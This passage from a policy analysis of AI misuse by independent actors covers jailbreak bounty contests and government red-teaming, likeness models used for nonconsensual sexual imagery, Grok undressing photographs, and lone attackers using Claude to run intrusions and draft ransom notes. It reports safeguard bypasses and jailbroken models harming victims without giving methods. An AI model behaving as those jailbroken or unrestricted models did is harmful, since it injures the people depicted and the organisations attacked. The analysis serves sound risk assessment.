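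So an unskilled person can get much less from other people's prompts than in 2023, at least on the best-protected closed models. That conclusion doesn't cover skilled people who develop new jailbreaks. The best evidence about them comes from contests.

### What bounty contests found

Anthropic has run several bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find and report weaknesses, to test the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). In the first, participants tried to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but that version of the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

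Anthropic then built a more usable version and in February 2025 invited the public to attack it for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a follow-up with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released.

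Before Fable 5 came out, the security company Gray Swan ran two contests with Anthropic. Participants in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, while a smaller private group attacked Fable 5 itself.

| Contest | Participants | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty, 2024 | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
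| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours, 300,000 chats | One universal jailbreak; four people passed every level |
| Gray Swan public contest, to 5 June 2026 | Not published | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Gray Swan private contest, to June 2026 | Not published | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |

The hours are Anthropic's estimates. The 2025 challenge averaged about 44 seconds per chat (3,700 hours over 300,000 chats), and Gray Swan's public contest averaged about 36 seconds per attempt. Most of those attempts can't have involved much thought, so "100,000 attempts" overstates how thoroughly the safeguards were tested.

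The contests also limited what participants could do. In Gray Swan's contest, they couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusals, could go back this way. It got Fable 5 to complete only 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, so Fable 5's protection was strong even against a better-equipped attacker.

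### Professionals with better access

Professional testers got further than the crowd. AISI had access to Fable 5's final safeguards before launch, and within a few hours its team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several consecutive steps of an attack, but not to complete long attacks reliably. AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time its team took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are.

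A small firm, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm had developed the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It didn't find a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed.

On the public evidence, AISI's jailbreak was more serious than either of the two that made the news. It covered exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and it partly worked on multi-step tasks. Anthropic reported it in the system card on the day of release, and the government took no public action over it.

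A month later, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, often within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), which cites Fortune. Some of them let the model complete long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits, which AISI hadn't managed reliably with Fable 5. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, the day after the White House approved it. This finding was broader than the one that had taken Fable 5 offline in June, so whether a jailbreak leads to a recall evidently depends on more than its severity.

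Institutions therefore found the most serious known jailbreaks of these two models. This doesn't prove that their people are more skilled, because AISI had privileged access and paid staff with days to spend on one target, while the contestants had a restricted interface. The one universal jailbreak in the 2025 challenge shows that members of the public can break strong safeguards when a company allows thousands of hours of attempts. Serious jailbreaks may also have gone unreported, since criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret.

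### Paid and unpaid testers

Contests make it harder to say who is independent. Someone who enters a public contest and chooses how to attack counts as independent, even though a company picked the target, but someone the company pays by the hour does not. Anthropic found its private contest so difficult for participants that it continued the work as hourly-paid testing, so the same person could have started as an independent actor and then become a contractor.

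This is cheap labour for the companies. Anthropic paid the winners of the 2025 challenge $55,000, or about $15 an hour for the 3,700 hours participants worked. The other 335 participants got nothing, though a company also learns from failed attempts which defences hold.

Jailbreakers who publish their results also give companies free testing. Anthropic studied Pliny's Fable 5 examples and checked its usage records because of them. A company can then fix a closed model for every user at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. But attackers can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it.

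Publishing a jailbreak helps both developers and attackers less when the model is open-weight. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it announced a $500,000 challenge for researchers who reported new risks. Pliny posted a jailbreak publicly almost at once instead of submitting it, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). OpenAI couldn't fix the copies people had downloaded, but the post helped attackers little because they could already remove the refusals permanently.

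In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic's finding that some of the June answers came from another model is a reason for caution. The claim is still plausible, given what AISI was finding at about the same time.

If the claim is true, keeping the jailbreak secret protects people only until someone else finds it. AISI often found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, but it had privileged access, so its speed is a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would take. Telling the developer in confidence would keep the method from attackers and let the company fix the weakness. In July, Anthropic opened a channel for such reports on Fable 5 through the bounty company HackerOne. A jailbreaker who uses it gives up the public credit that a post on X would bring, and has to trust Anthropic to judge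 the finding fairly. Some may be reluctant to trust it after the argument in June over what counted as a jailbreak.

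## Home-made image models and sexual images without consent

Hobbyists' fine-tuning has done its clearest harm with image models. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight image model to draw a particular woman without her consent doesn't have to get past a company's defences, as a jailbreaker does.

The practice started in late 2017, when an anonymous amateur with the Reddit username "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which a program had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The user told the technology site Motherboard that the program relied on free machine-learning libraries, including Google's TensorFlow.

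Academic researchers had already shown that software could alter faces convincingly in video. The Reddit user applied similar ideas to pornography and showed that a home computer was enough to do it. Within weeks somebody else released a version of the software for people who couldn't write code. The forum had about 90,000 members when Reddit closed it in February 2018.

### Likeness models

A face swap needs an existing video, whereas an image generator makes a new picture from a written description. In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights of one such generator, Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with another company, Runway, and academics at LMU Munich. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, which anyone running the model could switch off. OpenAI kept its rival model, DALL-E 2, on its own servers, where users couldn't remove the filters.

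Stable Diffusion could draw people in general and some celebrities whose pictures were common in its training data, but not a private person absent from that data. Hobbyists added new subjects with small add-on files, most of them LoRA corrections like those used to retrain language models at home. Each add-on supplies only what the model needs to draw one new subject, such as an art style, a make of car or a person's face. A *likeness model* is a model adapted in this way to depict a real person.

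A likeness model has a new but narrow ability, which is to depict someone whom its base model couldn't. Uncensoring a chatbot, by comparison, usually adds no knowledge. The rest of the picture still depends on what the company trained into the base model. Institutions also supplied most of the method. Researchers at Google and Boston University published a way to teach an image model a single subject in August 2022, and an individual developer then adapted LoRA, Microsoft's fine-tuning method, to Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists mainly added the photographs and the choice of whom to depict.

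### How many there were

The most detailed count is in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. They collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439, which were downloaded 14.9 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened, and people uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

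The researchers also examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer model family, excluding those with few downloads. Judging from names and descriptions, they found that about 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of these depicted women. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that the women had consented.

Most of the 100 most downloaded models on Civitai depicted actresses or musicians. But those 100 received only 9.6% of the downloads, and the rest went to a very large number of less popular models. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures. Uploaders tagged 1,165 models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

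About half of the 2,804 uploaders published only one model, while one account published 975. Tips on the site totaled roughly $1,500, or about 53 cents per uploader, so few people can have uploaded models for the tips, although some may have earned money elsewhere.

It is much harder to tell how many of the models people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. But some people presumably wanted a likeness model for jokes or fan art. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check what the models produced. Download counts aren't a reliable measure either, since one user might make thousands of pictures and another none.

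The count also leaves out models that people kept to themselves or shared privately. During the research, Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models. That is a possible conflict of interest, but the counts came from public records.

### Twenty pictures and a gaming card

Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, though several of the most popular models used around 200. Hawkins and colleagues write that training also takes 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes, but these figures come from an online tutorial's advertised claims, which the researchers didn't test. They describe the hardware as a consumer-grade laptop, which understates the requirement, since 24 gigabytes was the capacity of a top gaming card at the time. A hobbyist could still own or rent one, and only one person has to train a likeness model before everyone else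 can download it.

For comparison, Stable Diffusion's developers reported that the first version took 150,000 chip-hours to train, which is 600,000 times as much as a quarter of an hour on one card. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much of the work the base model's developer had already done, because the chips differ and the tutorial was for Flux, not Stable Diffusion.

Better base models also seem to have encouraged more people to make likeness models. The German company Black Forest Labs released its image model Flux in August 2024, and uploads to Civitai jumped the same month. In the researchers' sample, 35% of Flux add-ons depicted real people, compared with 11% of Stable Diffusion add-ons. The Flux share had reached 44% by December. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but the number of uncensored language models made by hobbyists rose similarly after major company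 releases.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, though the ban left downloaded copies untouched.

### Child sexual abuse images

Some people use the same technology to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, has tracked AI-made ones since 2023. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos as criminal (Internet Watch Foundation, *Harm without limits*, 2026). The latest figure is 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

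| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the release |

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 total leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, then rose sharply in 2026.

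The foundation suggests that some makers may have switched from still images to video in 2025, when several open video models came out. It also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how fast production is growing. They are probably also too low, because analysts can't see what people share privately, and they record an image as AI-made only when its source or file data shows that it is.

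According to the Internet Watch Foundation, open models remain the "tool of choice" for making this material because they run on the offender's own machine, where no company can see or block the requests. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on one forum. Offenders had trained some of them on images of known victims, who can be harmed again by such models years after the original abuse.

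The same forums discourage members from using company services such as xAI's chatbot Grok, for fear that the police could trace them. This is good evidence about organised offenders, who care about anonymity, but weaker evidence about teenagers who upload a classmate's photograph to an app, because they are unlikely to be on the forums.

### Nudify services

Commercial "nudify" services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An anonymous programmer sold an early desktop version in June 2019, built on a method that Berkeley researchers had published. The programmer withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Websites and chat bots later offered the same service for a fee, and by 2025 some could also make sexual videos, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

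These businesses don't count as independent actors, even when a few anonymous people run them. Many probably depend on open-weight models and on techniques that hobbyists refined, so part of the harm they do comes from hobbyist work. The businesses remove the remaining work for customers, who don't need a graphics card, software or a collection of photographs.

The research company Graphika found that 34 services that make sexual images of people without their consent drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. In 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 such sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, and estimated that they might earn up to $36 million a year in total. These visitor counts don't show how many images were made, because many visitors make none and others make several.

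Schoolchildren are among the users and the victims. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the images. Hundreds of British children have reported faked or altered sexual images of themselves, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). A survey by UNICEF and two partners suggests that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries were victims within a year. Those figures don't separate nudify services from likeness models or other tools.

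### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its X account. Interest rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

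Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported the New York Times's analysis. The newspaper ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

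The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that is

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the two estimates, because it is well under one percentage point either way for a random sample of 20,000. The Center covered two more days and counted men and children as well as women. Its definition was also broad, including anyone in underwear or swimwear.

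Neither total is a count of images made without consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't examine the original photographs or the requests. Its figure could therefore include images of Musk in a bikini and of people who don't exist. But both analyses missed images users made privately in Grok's app and on its website, which kept allowing sexual images after X restricted the public account in January.

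The Center also estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. This figure isn't comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's total for all of 2025, though it is almost three times as large. The Center based its estimate on 101 images in its sample and used a definition that includes swimwear, while the foundation's analysts check each image against British criminal law. In January 2026 they assessed 16 images that an offender claimed to have made with Grok, and three met the legal threshold. These images are far too few and unusual to correct the Center's estimate, but they show how much the count depends on the definition.

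### Whether one feature outproduced the hobbyists

Grok almost certainly put more sexualised images in public view than any known collection of hobbyists' deepfakes. One of the largest forums for these deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Even the lower estimate of Grok's images is about 42 times the number of videos. However, a video can do more harm than a picture, and the forum's videos were pornographic, while many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis.

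It is much less clear that Grok outproduced hobbyists' models once private images count too. Nobody knows how many sexual images people made with the likeness models they downloaded from Civitai, but it is possible to work out how many it would take to match Grok:

1.8 million images ÷ 14.9 million downloads ≈ 0.12 images per download

So if one download in eight led to a single sexual image, the hobbyists' models produced more in total. Using the Center's estimate of 3.0 million, the share would have to be one in five. Both shares seem likely to have been reached, since someone who takes the trouble to install a likeness model probably makes more than one picture with it, even if many of the pictures are innocent.

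Civitai's likeness models, however, averaged about 19,000 downloads a day over about 26 months, while Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over nine days. For the hobbyists to match Grok's rate, each download would have had to produce an average of more than ten sexual images. That is possible but far from certain, so Grok may well have produced such images faster while its public account was unrestricted.

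xAI supplied the model, the computing power and an audience of millions, and Grok often posted the picture where the woman and everyone who followed her could see it. The users supplied a photograph and a sentence. They were mostly independent people, so the harmful use was theirs, but they needed no hobbyist's model. The episode is a strong counterexample to the idea that keeping a model on a company's servers prevents this kind of harm. A company can prevent much of it if it chooses to, and X did reduce the number of images sharply once it limited the feature.

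### Why hobbyists matter more here than in biology

In the invented example at the start, two of a thousand novices succeeded at a hard task with AI's help. Making a sexual image with a finished model has very few steps that can fail. If nine in ten attempts succeed, 900 of a thousand novices would succeed.

The output is also most or all of the harm. Someone who gets a fake nude of a classmate needs, at most, a way to send it, while someone who gets instructions from an uncensored chatbot for growing a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail at any stage. The fake doesn't have to be perfect to do harm. One girl whose classmates had used a nudify app said she felt the same shame as if the picture had been real.

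People could already fake such images with photo-editing software, but each picture took skill and time. A hobbyist who makes an image model easier to use can therefore do a lot of damage without making it much more capable. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding of considerable marginal risk in this area.

Biology may still be the greater danger overall. One successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and even a low chance of that can outweigh many lesser harms.

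Hobbyists' contribution may also be shrinking. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, some newer models can copy a person's likeness from a single picture with no further training. Users of these models don't need an add-on to depict a particular person, because the developer has already built in that ability. Hobbyists can still remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version.

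## Crimes committed by lone and low-skilled users of AI

Making a fake nude with a ready-made model takes few steps, but breaking into a company's network and getting money out of it takes many. AI agents can now carry out many of these steps, so one person might manage a crime that used to need a gang. Nobody publishes a count of these crimes. Police don't always record what software was used, and AI companies describe only the misuse they find and choose to publish. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from a few investigated cases.

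Two of the five cases below became public when Japanese police arrested teenagers in 2025. The other three come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), and Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026).

| Case | Who | AI model | What the AI did | Damage | How it came to light |
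|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile, 2024 | Three boys aged 14 to 16 | ChatGPT | Helped improve their program | Phone lines in strangers' names, resold for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000) | Police investigation |
| Kaikatsu Club internet cafés, 2025 | A boy of 17 | ChatGPT | Helped write the attack program | Possible leak of about 7 million customers' details | Police investigation |
| Data extortion, 2025 | One operator | Claude | Did much of the intrusion and drafted ransom notes | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Anthropic's investigation of its own service |
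| Firewalls, early 2026 | One person or a small group | At least two commercial models | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Over 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries | Files the attacker left on a public server |
| "Trim", 2026 | One seller | Claude, plus the open-weight GLM-5 | Ran inside a hacking product | No known victims | Researchers reading a criminal forum |

All five relied on *hosted* models, which run on a company's servers. Only Trim is known to have used an open-weight model as well.

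### What the AI contributed

The Japanese cases are weak evidence that AI gives children the ability to hack. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT, but that doesn't show they would have failed without it. In 2020, before chatbots could have helped much, a 17-year-old in Florida led a takeover of famous people's Twitter accounts and collected over $100,000 in bitcoin, about twice what the Rakuten group allegedly made. Japanese press reports also say the Kaikatsu suspect had taught himself to program, so he was not a novice.

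The extortionist in Anthropic's case worked alone but was not a beginner either. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the operator had written down preferred methods for Claude to follow. Claude still made many of the decisions, including which data to take and how much money to demand. Using Claude mainly helped the operator attack more targets. The campaign reached at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

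The operator demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. If 17 victims each received one demand in that range, the demands totaled about $1.3 million to $8.5 million. Anthropic reported no payments, so the operator may have earned much less, or nothing. The theft of medical and financial records was harmful whether or not anybody paid.

Anthropic concluded that an attacker's skill no longer predicts how complex an attack will be. A skilled operator's campaign offers little support for this, but the firewall case is better evidence because AWS rated that attacker's ability as low to medium. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into about 15 firewalls a day on average, then used some of them to reach internal networks. At several organisations, the attacker stole every password record on the network. AWS saw activity that often comes before ransomware,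 but reported no ransomware.

The victims had left login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. Where a target had better defences, the attacker usually failed and moved on. The AI wrote technically accurate plans, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when something unexpected happened, and kept notes recording repeated failures. AI helped with the easy steps of the five-step task described at the start but did little for the hard ones, so the attacker succeeded mostly against targets that required no hard steps.

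AWS believes that an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The point about skill is more convincing than the one about size. In 2016, three young Americans working without AI released Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords. They were, however, good programmers, which the firewall attacker evidently was not.

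### Selling tools to other criminals

One person can also do harm by equipping others. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language forum, and 82 days later advertised a finished product there that looks for weaknesses in websites. Classified by Trim's status on each date, the guide counts as an independent actor's work and the product as the beginning of a business.

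Much of the product was other people's work. It used Claude for the most serious vulnerabilities, GLM-5 to write reports, and 14 existing security programs. Trim supplied the jailbreaks and put the parts together. The product also used instructions based on what Trim called a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, though Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

Trim's case is more worrying because it started so cheaply. According to Mascellino, Trim bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4. When someone buys through a reseller, Claude's developer may ban the account without learning who was using it. However, the product's speed and the jailbreaks' success rate are Trim's own claims, made on a forum full of potential customers. The research unit of Cato Networks, which sells network security, reported the case, and it doesn't show that anybody used the product in a crime.

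Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a wider trade in jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of the uncensored models behind such services. It maps which models on Hugging Face descended from which others, and which datasets they were trained on. A program then started from a smaller set of known examples and classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored.

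To check the program, Lin and colleagues examined a random sample of 84 of these models and found that all were uncensored. The true error rate is therefore probably below about 3.6% (3 divided by 84, a standard rule of thumb). The definition of "uncensored" is a bigger problem, because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including Mistral-7B, an unaltered base model. Mistral-7B alone had over 19 million downloads, and many of the people who downloaded it must have wanted it for ordinary work.

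The researchers then looked for services that ran on these models and found 52 among 188 web applications, another 229 applications on GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. These figures show that uncensored models reach criminals, but they don't measure crime. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and storytelling for adults as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and malicious code. Their example of a profitable service is Muah.AI, which reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If 14,000 people paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month from companionship and sexual role-play, not hacking.

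In forum listings, Lin and colleagues found experienced users teaching newcomers to build their own replacements for paid criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. WYSU reported a more recent example, in which someone on a cybercrime forum asked for AI help with scam calls and another user recommended Heretic, a hobbyist's tool. Criminals are evidently interested in the tool, but nobody has shown that the calls took place.

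### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were using agent software designed for *red teaming*, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that the results ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems.

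The officials said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they nevertheless described the software as giving attackers "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true, because an agent that tries every known weakness on every machine, learns from its failures and costs little to run can do a lot of damage without inventing anything. Such an agent mainly raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, though its thoroughness probably raises the chance of success too.

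The rise may not be due to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, because attackers may not need a model with such strong hacking skills. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that many attackers were doing well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

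This suggests that agent software accounts for a good part of the change. Hobbyists have been good at writing such software, so independent developers may share responsibility for the attacks if they wrote the tools.

None of this shows that lone attackers caused the rise. Cheap tools help beginners, but they also save professionals a lot of time. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use the most common of these tools. Loui was describing dozens of groups that CrowdStrike tracks.

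The rise in AI-assisted attacks may not mean a similar rise in attacks overall. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC's post, officials said software companies were finding many more vulnerabilities but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both statements could be true if established attackers were switching to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Reports may also have caught up during those three weeks.

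### Japan's data breaches

Japan has better figures on total breaches, which rose very fast. In April 2026, the Personal Information Protection Commission received 166 reports of personal data lost through unauthorised access. It received 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), according to the table in its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). From April to mid-October there were 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com.

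The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, which means many people must appear more than once. A few huge breaches account for much of the total. Six reports each involved more than 10 million people, or at least 60 million records together.

AI's role is unclear. The Commission's table doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but gives no evidence from particular cases. The timing matches what British officials saw, which is some evidence that AI played a part.

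One attack can also produce many reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same breach. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a separate survey by MM Research Institute, in which breaches at business cloud providers stayed below 10 a month until the summer, began to surge in October and reached 52 in November. An attack on one provider, Plaid, on 13 November affected about 2,200 companies. Part of October's jump may therefore reflect a few attacks on shared suppliers rather than hundreds of separate ones. Some of those attackers could still have been individuals, but the totals don't show whether any were.

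### What an organisation still adds

Britain's figures for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, give a rough idea of the share of incidents left for independent attackers. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). That leaves roughly 50 for all other attackers, including organised gangs. But states are especially drawn to infrastructure, so independent attackers probably account for a larger share of attacks on shops or small companies.

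Low-skilled users of AI don't always work alone. Anthropic also described a scheme, organised by the North Korean state, in which workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for the government. Without Claude, they seemed unable to do basic technical work or even write professional messages.

A well-organised group stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported that November. The sum is about 740 times the $8.5 million that the extortionist described by Anthropic might have demanded. The hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, according to Futurism's account of the exchange's investigation. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI.

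North Korea could already steal on a large scale. In February 2025 the FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. An AI model can help a lone attacker write code faster, but it's much harder for one person to keep up a deception for months.

### Planned violence

Police and court records contain a few cases in which an attacker consulted a chatbot. After a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already public online, along with warnings. The soldier had served in the US Army's special forces, so he was not a typical novice. In a case over the bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May, US prosecutors said the bomber had used an AI chat program to research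 explosives. These records do not establish that the attackers needed AI.

General information about explosives was easy to find long before chatbots, so the chatbots probably added little factual information in these cases. They may have saved time or made a plan feel more achievable, but that is harder to establish from a list of questions. WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need an uncensored model. The evidence about uncensored models is weaker still, because the claim from the pro-ISIS chat room may have been a boast and no court record supports it.

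### Which offenders come to light

Anthropic could investigate the extortionist because the attacks ran through its service. No company can investigate in this way when the model runs on an offender's own computer, so the five cases don't show that criminals prefer hosted models.

Suppose that half of all lone offenders use hosted models and half use local ones, and that investigators uncover 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. Hosted models would then appear in 10 of every 11 known cases. The chance that five known cases, picked at random, all involved hosted models would be

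(10/11)^5 ≈ 62%

The detection rates are invented, and the five cases aren't a random sample. But at those rates, five out of five would be quite likely even if local models were behind half of the crime. The NCSC's mention of open models is useful because the agency hears from victims and doesn't depend on an AI company's records.

Investigators also find careless people more easily. AWS learned so much about the firewall attacker because they left attack plans, stolen data and source code unencrypted on a public server. A more careful attacker with the same AI might have remained unknown. The published cases therefore probably make lone offenders look less skilled than they are, and may overstate beginners' share of AI-assisted crime.

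Other biases make AI's role look bigger. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise AI-assisted attacks, and they sometimes apply that label loosely. AWS had strong evidence in the firewall case, including AI-written plans, but it also cited weaker signs, such as code comments that merely repeated a function's name. As AI becomes a normal way to write software, most new malware will contain AI-written code, and the label "AI-assisted" will be very weak evidence that the criminal needed the help.

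Identifying attackers may get harder. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes repeat attackers difficult to recognise. For now the attacks are fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may make them harder to detect. Detecting an attack doesn't reveal whether a gang, a government or one person at home was running the agent. Police can sometimes find that out by seizing a suspect's computer, which may still hold a downloaded model and its saved conversations.

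## Community and home biology laboratories

An AI model can break into a network from the computer it runs on, but anyone who wants to act on its advice about biology needs a laboratory. Several thousand people are already interested in do-it-yourself (DIY) biology, which is done outside universities and companies, and many of them experiment in shared laboratories, garages or kitchens. If AI makes dangerous biology easier, they are an obvious group to worry about.

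### From garages to shared laboratories

The idea took shape around 2000, when a draft of the human genome led journalists to predict that amateurs would soon explore DNA as amateur astronomers explore the sky. In 2005 the researcher Rob Carlson described in Wired how he had set up a garage laboratory with equipment bought online. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio.org in 2008. It began as a message board and meetings in bars around Cambridge, Massachusetts, where people did simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries.

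The founders had close ties to institutions. Bobe worked for the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Cowell worked for iGEM, a genetic engineering contest for students. The 2008 recession also helped, because shrinking biotechnology companies sold their used equipment cheaply on eBay. This history comes from *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Grushkin is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded Genspace, the first community laboratory.

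Genspace opened in Brooklyn in 2010, and BioCurious followed in Sunnyvale, California. Membership fees, classes and donations fund laboratories like these. In 2013 membership cost about $85 to $100 a month, and a course with 9 to 12 hours of laboratory work cost $150 to $300.

There were at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America in 2013. DIYbiosphere, a volunteer directory, now lists 64 worldwide. That is probably an undercount, since a laboratory appears only if somebody adds it, though the directory may also include some that have closed. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) reports that a group in Montreal gave up its premises in 2022, one in Toronto seems to have gone dormant, and British groups lost members after the pandemic began.

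The number of people is even less certain. DIYbio.org's message board had 3,300 members in 2013 and has since passed 5,100. Some members have probably never done lab work, while other people experiment at home without joining any group.

### Whether "amateur" is the right word

Two surveys give a rough picture of the members. Grushkin and colleagues ran one online in early 2013. Anna Verena Eireiner, a sociologist at Cambridge, ran the other from March to November 2021 and reported it in *Extra-institutional science* (2025).

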